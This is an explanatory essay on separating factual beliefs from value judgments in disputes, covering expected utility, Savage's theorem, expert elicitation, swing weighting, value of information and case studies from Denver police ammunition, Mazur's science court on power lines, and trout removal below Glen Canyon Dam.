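# Separating beliefs from preferences when an AI assistant advises people who disagree

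## Splitting a choice into probabilities and utilities

Decision analysis is a family of methods for working through hard choices by separating how likely each outcome is from how good it would be. Probabilities express a person's beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and utilities are numbers that express how much that person values each outcome.

The same separation can apply to a disagreement between two people, who may back different options because they expect different things to happen or because they care about different things. More evidence can in principle settle a dispute about probabilities, but it does much less to settle a dispute about values, which people usually have to resolve by bargaining or voting. An AI assistant that advises people on both sides would be more useful if it could tell which kind of dispute they were having.

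### Expected utility

Suppose a town must decide whether to spray a wetland against mosquitoes that carry a virus. Spraying prevents any outbreak but certainly harms the wetland. Doing nothing leaves the wetland unharmed but risks an outbreak. Anna wants to spray and Ben does not.

The usual rule for putting beliefs and values back together is expected utility: the sum, over possible states of the world, of each state's probability times the utility of the outcome there. Write $f$ for an option, $s_i$ for the states, $P$ for probability and $u$ for utility:

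$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))$$

A person who follows the rule picks the option with the highest $U$. The town faces two states: without spraying, an outbreak would come, or it would not. Let $p$ be the probability that it would. Spraying costs a person the ecological loss $E$ in both states. Doing nothing costs the outbreak loss $O$ in one state and nothing in the other, so its expected cost is $pO$. The person should spray when $pO$ is larger than $E$, or in other words when

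$$p \times \frac{O}{E} > 1$$

Anna puts the probability of an outbreak at 0.30 and thinks an outbreak would be 5 times as bad as the ecological damage. Multiplying these gives 1.5, so she sprays. Ben's figures are 0.10 and 4, which give 0.4, so he leaves the wetland alone.

Splitting a choice into probabilities and utilities is informative only if people's preferences contain two separable ingredients. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage worked out conditions under which they do. He started only with preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, if a person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, then exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function, reproduces them through the formula above. The utility function is unique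 except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

That exception doesn't affect the figure of 5, which is a ratio between two differences in Anna's utility and stays the same whatever zero and unit she chooses. So the figure is a fact about Anna. But the theorem doesn't support the claim that an outbreak would hurt Anna more than it would hurt Ben, because their scales have no common unit.

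Preferences alone can determine a person's beliefs. Suppose someone can bet on a coin landing heads or tails, for the same prize, and she prefers to bet on heads. Presumably she thinks heads is more likely, since the prize is the same either way. Savage built this idea into an axiom that *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) labels "independence of beliefs from tastes": if she would rather stake a good prize on one event than on another, she must keep that ranking of the events when the prizes change. This prevents the stakes from altering her beliefs. Another axiom, state neutrality, prevents the state of the world from altering her tastes by requiring her to rank outcomes the same way whichever state turns out to be actual. Savage in effect assumed that beliefs and tastes are separate in individual preferences, and then proved that the separation holds for all her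 preferences taken together.

Preferences must also be complete and transitive, and if two acts give the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome must not change their ranking. Savage also needed a continuum of events. Abdellaoui and Wakker derive the same kind of representation from weaker assumptions that some finite sets of states can satisfy.

How much the theorem implies about a person's psychology is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records the objection that the derived functions need not match the person's actual beliefs and desires, though it also calls the match the best explanation of preferences that fit the axioms. Uniqueness also fails if we allow state-dependent utility, meaning that the same prize may be worth more to a person in one state than in another.

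### Asking for probabilities

Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of every conceivable act, including odd ones such as an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody starts with such a ranking, so analysts ask about beliefs and values directly. Belief elicitation means asking people for probabilities, or for estimates of what an action would cause.

The main problem is overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the truth about half the time. In their first experiment, which compared information technology professionals with students, experts were about as overconfident as novices. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

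Much of elicitation practice is a response to this. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one procedure. A facilitator privately asks each expert for the lowest plausible value of some quantity, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. The extremes come first so that experts do not anchor on their best guess. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst rescales every range to a common level, often 80%. If an expert gives a range of 40 to 100 with a best guess of 60 and 50% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives a range of 28 to 124. For the probability of a single event, such as an outbreak, the facilitator leaves out the confidence question.

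The experts then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them, without having to agree. Each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates. In one exercise, a group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count on a stretch of the Great Barrier Reef. The first average was 10.16, because one expert's figure was far higher than the rest. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

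Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report a broader test than that favourable example in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They recruited 76 people to forecast 14 events on the reef, 13 of which could later be checked, and measured both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. With perfect calibration, 80% of the ranges people gave would have contained the true value. For the typical group, 69% did in the first round and 77% in the second. Six of the eight groups were more accurate in the end than three quarters of the individuals. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look alone might account for some of the gain.

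The extra confidence question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). According to its abstract, as quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges from this format contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier studies.

Practitioners disagree about how to combine several experts' judgements. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compare five protocols from health care in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. In one, a facilitator leads the group to a consensus, and in another, the analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. The evidence does not yet strongly favour any of the five. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*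 reports that almost every choice of method lacks empirical support.

Soares and colleagues also warn of motivational bias, which arises when experts have a stake in the answer. An expert may overestimate the chance of the outcome she hopes for. In a dispute like the town's, this is arguably a worse problem than overconfidence. If Ben understates the chance of the outbreak because he loves the wetland, his 0.10 already reflects some of his values. Hemming and colleagues sensibly restrict their questions to facts rather than value judgments, but experts can still give partisan answers to factual questions.

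### Asking for utilities

Preference elicitation means asking people how much each outcome is worth to them relative to the others. The classic method is the standard gamble, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An analyst offers you either Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until you like both options equally. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

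We can ask the same question in the town. The best outcome is an untouched wetland and no outbreak, and the worst is an outbreak. Anna chooses between a sprayed wetland for sure and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. She is indifferent when the gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome. Spraying therefore lowers her utility by 0.2 on a scale where an outbreak lowers it by 1, so the ratio of the outbreak loss to the spraying loss is 5. Ben is indifferent at 75%, which makes his ratio 4. Anna would therefore spray at any outbreak probability above 0.20, and Ben at any above 0.25.

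The method assumes that people weigh gambles by expected utility, but they often do not. In the best-known counterexample, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second pair only removes a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars from both options in the first, so no utility function fits both preferences. A standard gamble also compares a sure thing with a risk. If Anna values certainty for its own sake, she might require an 85% chance instead of 80%, and the analyst would record a ratio of nearly 7 when her view of the two harms supports only 5.

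When options differ in many respects, analysts often use swing weighting instead. They weight each objective by how much it matters to move from its worst available level to its best. The question "How important is the wetland compared with public health?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify how much wetland damage or how much illness is at stake. But Anna can say that if preventing the outbreak gets 100 points, sparing the wetland the damage from this particular spray gets 20. If the town found a spray that did half the harm, she should cut the 20 to about 10, even though she cares about the wetland as much as before.

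Healy (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Support of Management and Research*, a set of preliminary slides for the U.S. Geological Survey, gives a real example from California. Managers had to choose among 11 plans for releasing water from reservoirs, weighing the survival of the Delta smelt, a small fish, against water supply. Participants had to compare a predicted minimum number of smelt that ranged from about 39,000 to about 1.8 million across the plans with exports by one of the two big water projects that varied by about a fifth. Healy lists different overall scores for four participants, but for all four a plan to maximize water supply came first or tied for first and the two plans designed for the smelt came last, which shows that people who weigh outcomes differently can still favor the same plan.

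### Value of information

Once probabilities and utilities are specified, an analyst can work out whether learning more before acting is worthwhile. The value of information is the expected gain from settling an uncertainty before choosing. Healy's practical question is whether the decision would depend on which hypothesis is true. In California, that meant running two rival models of river flow to see whether the ranking of the plans changed.

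We measure Anna's losses in units of ecological damage. Spraying causes a loss of 1, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, so spraying is her better option. If she could find out in advance whether an outbreak was coming, she would spray only when it was, and her expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.30. The information is therefore worth 0.7 to her. The same calculation gives 0.3 for Ben.

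The value is zero if the answer could not change the choice. Someone who thought an outbreak less bad than the damage from spraying would never spray, and would gain nothing from even a perfect forecast. A weak forecast can be worthless to Anna too. If a mosquito count could only move her probability to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.40, she would spray whatever the count, since her threshold for spraying is 0.20. This sense of "value" is narrow, and biologists might want the count for other reasons.

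### The swap test

Anna and Ben differ on both probability and loss ratio, so looking at these numbers is not enough to tell which difference accounts for their disagreement about spraying. A simple check, the swap test, is to recompute each party's best option with the other party's probabilities, and then with the other party's utilities. The table applies it to the original case and to two variations in which the probabilities stay at 0.30 for Anna and 0.10 for Ben but the loss ratios change. Each entry is probability times loss ratio, and a person sprays when it exceeds 1.

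| Loss ratios | Own numbers | After swapping probabilities | After swapping ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 5, Ben 4 | Anna 1.5, Ben 0.4 | Anna 0.5, Ben 1.2 | Anna 1.2, Ben 0.5 |
| Anna 20, Ben 2 | Anna 6, Ben 0.2 | Anna 2, Ben 0.6 | Anna 0.6, Ben 2 |
| Anna 5, Ben 2 | Anna 1.5, Ben 0.2 | Anna 0.5, Ben 0.6 | Anna 0.6, Ben 0.5 |

With ratios of 5 and 4, both people would change their choices if they swapped beliefs, but neither would if they swapped values, so it is fair to call this a dispute about the outbreak. If a study settled the probability at 0.10, neither would spray, and at 0.30, both would.

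With ratios of 20 and 2, by contrast, Anna sprays at either probability and Ben refuses at either. Although they disagree about the epidemiology, a study that decided between 0.10 and 0.30 would not change either person's choice.

In the last case, where Anna's ratio is 5 and Ben's is 2, Anna drops spraying if she takes on either Ben's probability or his ratio. Ben adopts spraying only if he takes on both of Anna's numbers. An adviser who started from Anna's position could therefore truthfully say that the dispute is about the probability, or that it is about the values, while one who started from Ben's would have to say that neither is enough by itself. The dispute has no unique split between the two. Research could still end it, but only if it supported Ben's probability of 0.10, in which case neither would spray. At Anna's 0.30, she would still spray and he still would not.

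The table shows why. Anna with Ben's probability has the same product as Ben with Anna's ratio, so there are only two mixed products to check. A single difference accounts for the dispute if they fall on opposite sides of 1, while both differences are needed to explain it if they fall on the same side. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between Anna and Ben in the last case is about 55% probability and 45% values, but those percentages don't show what would change Ben's mind, which is presumably what the town wants to know.

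The test is also only as reliable as its inputs. With the earlier ratios of 5 and 4, if Anna's probability is really 0.24 instead of 0.30, she still sprays. But Ben, using her probability, now gets 0.96 and doesn't spray, so a disagreement that seemed to be purely about beliefs no longer has a unique split between beliefs and preferences. An error of six percentage points is well within the range expected from a careful elicitation, let alone a casual conversation.

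Anna and Ben are also unusually easy to work with because they have stable numbers, report them honestly, and keep their hopes out of their forecasts. Real stakeholders (people and bodies with a stake in a decision or a right to a say in it) may do none of this. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) also proved, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, that the separation open to one person breaks down when a group tries to pool beliefs and values separately under some reasonable-looking conditions. The arithmetic therefore doesn't settle when the split holds among people who are actually in dispute, or whether making it helps them decide.

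## Two early trials: police bullets in Denver and power lines in New York

### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition, arguing that the conventional round-nosed bullet did too little to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more reliably, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The dispute led to a draft law, an *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

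According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, both sides argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet would do with what the city wanted it to do. Officials were judging ballistics, while the ballistics experts were in effect making policy.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman stepped in and divided the work. They first found out from the policy makers what mattered in a bullet, and arrived at three things: how well it stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The usual way to combine such judgments is a weighted sum. Write $S$, $I$ and $B$ for a bullet's ratings on stopping, injury and bystanders, scored so that higher is better:

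$$V = w_S S + w_I I + w_B B$$

The ratings are the factual part and the weights are the value part. Hammond and Adelman set the three weights equal, which led them to a bullet that, in their words, "has greater stopping effectiveness and is less apt to cause injury" than the standard one, and also threatened bystanders less. The police department and the City Council accepted it, and the police began using it.

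Such a bullet could exist because stopping power depends on the width of the entry wound, while danger to bystanders depends on how deeply the bullet penetrates. A bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound can therefore do better on both, which was hard to notice while everyone was arguing about whole bullets instead of considering each effect separately.

It also made Denver an easy case, because a bullet that beats the old one on all three ratings beats it under any positive weights. People with very different values could therefore agree to the change, much as with the California reservoir plans. The weights could matter only when comparing the recommended bullet with other new ones.

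For that comparison, equal weights are less neutral than they look. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving each a third of the weight therefore puts roughly two thirds on what is nearly a single quality and leaves one third for stopping power. Equal weights also don't reflect how much the bullets differ on each dimension, which swing weighting was designed to handle. Someone who cared mainly about officers' safety could fairly have objected to equal weights.

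*Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, a later paper on the same theme, attributes wasted knowledge and unnecessary disputes to the failure to separate fact from value. Denver fits that description well, but it is weak evidence about disputes in which no option is best on everything people care about.

Hammond also knew from laboratory experiments that people can disagree even when their beliefs and values are similar. In a typical experiment, researchers paired people who used the same clues in different ways and asked them to agree on a long series of judgments. Dhami and Mumpower report that the partners gradually gave up their conflicting rules and adopted similar ones. They kept disagreeing because they applied the new rules less consistently than their old ones, and this inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the remaining differences between the rules. If Anna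 and Ben agreed on every number but did the multiplication in their heads, they might still end up on opposite sides. An explicit calculation like the one in Denver removes that kind of disagreement.

### The science court

Hammond and Adelman could use the ballistics experts' ratings directly. But in many disputes the experts are on opposite sides, and someone first has to find out what they disagree about.

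In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz published a proposal for separating questions of fact from questions of policy, which journalists later nicknamed the science court. Scientists on opposing sides would argue about the facts in front of judges who were also scientists but had no ties to either side. The judges would have no say over policy. They might decide whether a given amount of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity. Before the hearing, a referee would collect factual claims from each side, find out which ones the other side accepted, and try to reword the rest so that evidence could confirm or refute them.

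The sociologist Allan Mazur had independently made a similar proposal and joined the government task force that developed the idea. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the White House turned to other priorities, and the plan faded.

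That left open whether anyone could do the referee's job, because the two sides are usually hostile and the referee can't make them cooperate. Mazur decided to try it himself on a dispute about power lines. More recently, researchers have tried giving the job to language models.

### Power lines in New York

Citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota were fighting the construction of very high-voltage transmission lines. Some of their objections were about health, because the lines produce low-frequency electric and magnetic fields, but others were not. Farmers resented being forced to sell strips of their land, and some opponents thought the lines would encourage nuclear power plants or that the utility companies did not serve the public. In Minnesota, protesters clashed with national guardsmen.

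The leading scientific critics in New York were Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse. Four other experts had argued that the fields were not hazardous. Mazur wrote to all of them, introduced himself as nonpartisan, and asked them to help list the disputed facts. He later described what happened in a chapter he wrote with Marino and Becker in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, adapted from a 1979 article.

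The two critics in the dispute also co-wrote the main account of it, but none of the four pro-line experts did. According to a note to the chapter, Mazur acted independently during the exercise, and he and the critics decided afterwards to write it up together. The chapter reproduces both of the critics' lists, so readers can judge how much the wording improved. But it quotes the pro-line experts only briefly and doesn't name them, so readers have to take more about them on trust.

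#### The first list

Only Marino and Becker produced a list, which made three claims:

1. Low-frequency fields "can cause biological effects" in people exposed to them.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. No effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be nonhazardous.

Most of the pro-line experts objected that these claims were vague and untestable, and they had a point. Refuting the first would require showing that no field of this type could ever affect anyone in any way, and "biological effects" covers so much that there would always be something left to check. The second has no definite meaning until someone says how probable a "likely" effect must be. The third puts the entire burden of proof on the other side, which would have to rule out every possible harm.

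In another of Mazur's examples of this problem, an opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed that a science court consider whether exhaust from a fleet of them would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". That sounds precise, but even a tiny reduction would make it true. Mazur doesn't think experts usually do this on purpose. A scientist with few resources who takes on an established industry will naturally tend to make claims that are hard to disprove.

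Claims like these are also useless for making a decision. If Anna says only that an outbreak *can* happen, Ben can agree and still refuse to spray, because she hasn't given a probability to multiply by the loss.

#### The revised list

Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Marino and Becker rewrote their list. They now specified a 765-kilovolt line of the design that two utilities had submitted to New York regulators in January 1974. People exposed to its field for "a period as short as five years", they predicted, would be more likely than an unexposed control group to differ in four respects:

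- growth, such as height and weight
- biological stress, measured by indicators such as blood pressure and by stress-related diseases
- the functioning of the nervous and cardiovascular systems, as shown for example by recordings of brain and heart activity
- behaviour, including reaction time and short-term memory

Researchers could now test the critics' claims by comparing exposed and unexposed people to see whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

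Two of the pro-line experts found the new claims specific enough to judge, and disagreed with them. A third still thought they were "almost impossible to judge" and asked for a more exact field strength and length of exposure. He also wanted a complete list of measurements, since otherwise the critics could respond to any negative result by proposing to measure something else. The fourth did not comment. In his 1993 retrospective, Mazur writes that the pro-line scientists generally found the revision much improved, which is a little more favorable than their responses were. Mazur stopped there because he thought he had already shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues.

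Another round would have been worthwhile. The revised list names 18 measurements or types of disease. If the fields do nothing, researchers test each item at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive result is $1-0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. Real measurements such as height and weight are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but the problem remains. Nobody could have refuted the critics' earlier claim, but if any single difference could vindicate them, luck could easily confirm the revised version, so the two sides needed to agree in advance on which results would count.

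The revision also no longer addressed hazard. Stress-related disease is plainly bad, but a difference in brain recordings may not hurt anyone, and the critics did not predict how large any difference would be. A state deciding whether to allow the line would need to know how big the effects were and how much they mattered to people.

#### A dispute that vanished

The two sides had been in conflict since 1974, and their experts had testified in the same hearings, but they had almost no direct contact until Mazur's exercise in 1977. Marino and Becker believed that one of the pro-line experts thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, so they opened their first list by asserting that such effects were possible. When Mazur asked, the expert denied holding this view, which removed at least one point of dispute.

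The expert may have been more careful in a letter to a referee than in a heated public hearing. Even so, nobody had checked. The swap test would not have caught the mistake, because its inputs would have been wrong. If Ben puts the probability of an outbreak at 0.10 and Anna thinks he puts it at zero, she will spend her time arguing that outbreaks are possible, which he already accepts.

Mazur found the same pattern in other small trials, such as the hearings Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. The experts disagreed about less than anyone had expected, and they could not settle their remaining disagreements, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that a science court did not need judges, because they would nearly always have to report that nobody knew the answer. A referee who helped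 both sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about would be enough.

#### Why the pro-line experts refused a public test

With the claims refined, Mazur hoped the experts would debate them in public. The pro-line experts refused as a group. One called the adversarial format "anti-science", and one dismissed Marino's arguments as "sophistic". Another worried that a hearing would give those arguments undeserved credibility. One feared that an untried procedure might "go wrong", and one pointed out that a science court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and so affect the country's electricity system.

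Mazur thinks the experts refused mainly for strategic reasons, because a debate was more likely to help the other side than their own. He reports that in every trial the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the side winning it had to be pushed. That is good evidence for a strategic motive, although it comes from only a handful of cases. Such a motive doesn't make the experts' stated objections wrong. The procedure was untested, and scientists do not normally settle questions by adversarial debate. The same experts had been willing to criticize the lists by letter but refused to debate in public.

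Mazur thinks disputes like this one are mainly about political goals, and that a ruling on the facts would probably not move the people already fighting. A farmer who objects to the forced sale of land would oppose the power line even if its fields were harmless, so information about the fields has zero value for that farmer's decision. Mazur still favors settling the facts because a credible report might well sway people who have not taken sides.

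### Are blatant values the only ones that matter?

Critics of the science court argued that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. Mazur replies that they don't need to be. In the chapter with Marino and Becker, he proposes removing only "blatant" value statements, such as a claim about how many cancers are acceptable. Values that all sides share can stay, as can values too subtle to affect a practical decision.

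The power line exercise supports part of this. None of the claims on the revised list is about whether to build the line, and someone could investigate them without taking a position on that. But values can affect the decision even when they are hard to spot. Mazur mentions the convention that a result counts as statistically significant only if the probability of wrongly rejecting the "no effect" hypothesis is below 0.05. At 0.06, a science court could report that the claim had failed, even though the result would suggest a real effect. Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad it is to miss a real hazard compared with raising a false alarm, and a family living next to the line would presumably judge that differently from the utility. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond made a related point in 1996 that people who must act under uncertainty can make mistakes in either direction, and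 these mistakes favour one group over another. A referee could avoid some of this problem by reporting the estimated effect and its uncertainty instead of a verdict.

By 1993 Mazur was calling the objection about facts and values a "red herring", because in practice he had never had serious trouble separating the two. But in the same journal issue, Cranor (1993) concluded in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* that science courts did not, on balance, have high potential for regulating substances that cause cancer.

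Mazur's trials show that a referee can remove value judgments from the wording of a claim. Rewording does not remove motivational bias, which could have affected the critics' beliefs about the danger as easily as those of the pro-line experts. Neither side had to state a probability for any of the effects, so Mazur could not tell how far apart their beliefs were.

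## Trout removal below Glen Canyon Dam

In 2010 the US Geological Survey ran a more complete exercise than Mazur's, in a dispute about killing trout in the Grand Canyon. Eight government agencies and Tribes gave numbers for their values and, separately, for their beliefs, so we can calculate whether their disagreement about the facts could have changed the decision.

### The dispute

The humpback chub is an endangered fish that lives in the Colorado River downstream of Glen Canyon Dam, in Arizona. Most of the chub in the Grand Canyon live near where the Little Colorado River joins the main river. Trout, which state and federal agencies introduced for anglers, eat young chub and compete with them for food. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, has a legal duty not to jeopardize the chub's survival and had agreed to control the trout as part of that duty.

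In the first attempt, from 2003 to 2006, crews used an electric current to stun fish near the confluence and removed more than 23,000 of them. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Non-native Fish Control Downstream from Glen Canyon Dam* (2011), rainbow trout in that stretch fell from about 6,450 to about 620, while adult chub rose from roughly 5,000 to 7,650. But trout were declining throughout the river in those years, and the water was warmer, which may have suited the chub. Nobody could tell how much of the chub increase the removals caused. By 2009 the trout were back to their former numbers.

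The confluence is also sacred to several Tribes. It figures in the Pueblo of Zuni's accounts of creation, and the Hopi hold that they agreed to be caretakers of the Canyon when they emerged into this world. Tribes objected to the killing from the start. The agencies first responded by grinding the dead trout into fertilizer for the Hualapai Tribe's gardens, so that the fish would at least serve a purpose. After another removal trip in 2009, the Zuni protested in writing against the "taking of life" and asked for formal consultation. The government then cancelled the trips planned for 2010.

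The dispute was partly about facts, because the Tribes and some other stakeholders doubted that removing trout helped the chub. It was also about values. Some Tribes feel responsible for all life in the Canyon, including fish that people brought there, while federal law protects the chub and anglers want plenty of trout.

### The workshops

The Interior Department asked for a structured process in which the parties could give their views before the Bureau made its decision. *Non-Native Fish Control below Glen Canyon Dam* (Runge, Bean and colleagues, 2011) describes the two workshops held for this purpose in October and November 2010. By then, the wider program for managing the river had held years of meetings. *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* (Susskind, Camacho and Schenk, 2010) criticized that program for, among other things, lacking clear goals and a clear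 procedure for joint fact-finding. The workshops were meant to provide both for a single decision.

Participants first listed what they cared about, from respect for sacred sites to the trout catch and the value of the dam's electricity. They then put together 27 possible plans, and the analysts carried 13 through to the end. Three of these matter most here:

- **No action.** Leave the trout in the main river alone. The National Park Service would still remove trout from one tributary.
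- **Lethal upstream removal.** Catch trout in a stretch just below Lees Ferry, some 50 miles above the confluence, before they can swim down to the chub. Crews would also work at the confluence whenever trout there became too numerous. They would kill the fish and use them as animal feed.
- **Live upstream removal.** Do the same, but move the trout alive to ponds on Tribal land.

Teams of specialists predicted how well each plan would meet each objective. For the chub, two biologists built a population model in about two weeks and used it to estimate the chance that the adult population would stay above 6,000 for 30 years.

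Three hypotheses could change those predictions. The first was that rainbow trout limit the chub's recovery. The second was that the Bureau could reduce trout numbers by varying the flow of water from the dam. The third was that occasional very high flows, which the Bureau uses to rebuild sandbars, cause a lasting increase in trout. A panel of scientists estimated the probability of each, using the four questions described earlier (lowest, highest, best guess and confidence). Their average best guesses were 0.653 for the trout hypothesis, 0.713 for the flow hypothesis and 0.5 for the high-flow hypothesis.

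Representatives of five agencies and three Tribes then used swing weighting to weight 20 objectives. Separately, they stated their own probabilities for the three hypotheses and were free to adopt the panel's. Runge and colleagues stress that weighting objectives and assigning probabilities are different kinds of judgment.

The Hopi representative gave the chub's recovery a weight of 0.211, the highest of anyone. The Fish and Wildlife Service gave it the lowest, 0.098, even though the agency is responsible for protecting the species. But it put a lot of weight on the related goal of having fewer trout in the park.

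The analysts scored each plan for each party by multiplying the plan's results by the party's weights, adding the products, and averaging over the hypotheses. In the table, "cultural weight" is the total weight on the four objectives about sacred sites and respect for life.

| Party | Probability that trout limit chub | Cultural weight | Best plan | Its score | Score of no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
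| Arizona Game and Fish | 0.653 | 0.134 | Lethal upstream | 0.672 | 0.598 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 0.653 | 0.161 | Lethal upstream | 0.589 | 0.527 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 0.653 | 0.143 | Lethal upstream | 0.649 | 0.497 |
| Navajo | 0.653 | 0.160 | Lethal upstream | 0.648 | 0.498 |
| Hopi | 0.463 | 0.352 | Live upstream | 0.618 | 0.563 |
| National Park Service | 0.500 | 0.186 | Live upstream | 0.651 | 0.647 |
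| Western Area Power Administration | 0.780 | 0.195 | Live upstream | 0.565 | 0.432 |
| Zuni | 0.653 | 0.313 | Live upstream | 0.558 | 0.462 |

All eight favored removing trout upstream, but they differed over whether to kill the fish. That choice did depend on the weights. Greater weight on cultural objectives or the chub favored live removal, while greater weight on cost or sport fishing favored killing.

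### Could the factual disagreement have changed the choice?

The parties' probabilities for the trout hypothesis ran from 0.463 to 0.780, which looks like a substantial disagreement. To see whether it mattered, we can take the average of everyone's weights and compare the plans in a world where trout limit the chub and in one where they do not. Runge and colleagues report scores for all eight combinations of the three hypotheses. Averaging over the other two gives:

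| Plan | If trout do not limit chub | If trout limit chub | At a probability of 0.653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.821 | 0.331 | 0.501 |
| Lethal upstream removal | 0.712 | 0.549 | 0.606 |
| Live upstream removal | 0.709 | 0.547 | 0.603 |

If trout are harmless to the chub, removing them wastes money, disturbs the Canyon and kills fish for nothing, so no action is better by 0.109. If trout are harmful, lethal removal is better by 0.218. Write $p$ for the probability that they are harmful. Removal is the better choice when

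$$0.218\,p > 0.109\,(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is greater than about 0.33. Leaving harmful trout in the river is twice as costly a mistake as removing harmless ones, so removal wins unless the trout are at least twice as likely to be harmless as harmful.

No party's probability was that low. At the Hopi figure of 0.463, removal scores 0.637 and no action 0.594. At the power agency's 0.780, the scores are 0.585 and 0.439. With average weights, then, any combination of the parties' beliefs would have led to the same choice, so they could have agreed on what to do without settling their disagreement about the science.

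This result is more useful than a finding that the parties agreed, because they probably could not have agreed about trout ecology. Before the workshops, opinions ranged from near dismissal of any effect of trout on chub to near certainty that there was one.

### The value of settling each hypothesis

The same numbers show what more research would have been worth. Without it, the best available plan is lethal removal, with an expected score of 0.606. Suppose instead that a perfect study could settle the trout hypothesis first. There is a 0.653 chance that it would find trout harmful, in which case managers would go ahead with removal as before and gain nothing from having waited. There is a 0.347 chance that it would find them harmless. Managers would then switch to no action and do better by 0.109. The expected gain is

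$$0.347 \times 0.109 \approx 0.038$$

or 6.2% of 0.606.

The value of finding out whether high flows increase trout is zero. If they do, the expected score of lethal removal drops from 0.633 to 0.578, a bigger difference than the 0.038 above, but the score of no action drops even further, from 0.559 to 0.443. Removal is better in both cases, so knowing which one holds would not change what anyone should do.

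Learning whether the flow hypothesis is true also has no value, for a slightly different reason. Neither removal nor no action relies on flow changes, so their scores are the same either way. The hypothesis affects only the plans that use flow changes, and none of those ranks first in any scenario. The closest scores 0.492, against 0.509 for the top-ranked plan, in the scenario where trout are harmful, high flows increase their numbers and flow changes work. All of the value of information therefore comes from resolving the trout hypothesis.

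Runge and colleagues treat 6.2% as a small gain, which is questionable. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every score would leave every choice the same but cut the figure to about 2%. Comparing differences is more informative. Choosing removal over no action improves the expected score by 0.105, and perfect information about the trout would add another 0.038, over a third as much again. Real studies are imperfect and slow, so they would be worth less, but the 6.2% figure doesn't show that research on trout and chub was unimportant.

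### Average weights hide a close call

No party held the average weights. Under the National Park Service's own weights, live removal scored 0.651 and no action scored 0.647, nearly a tie. The Service had given the trout hypothesis a probability of 0.5. If its scores are about as sensitive to that probability as the average scores are, its break-even point is around 0.49 instead of 0.33.

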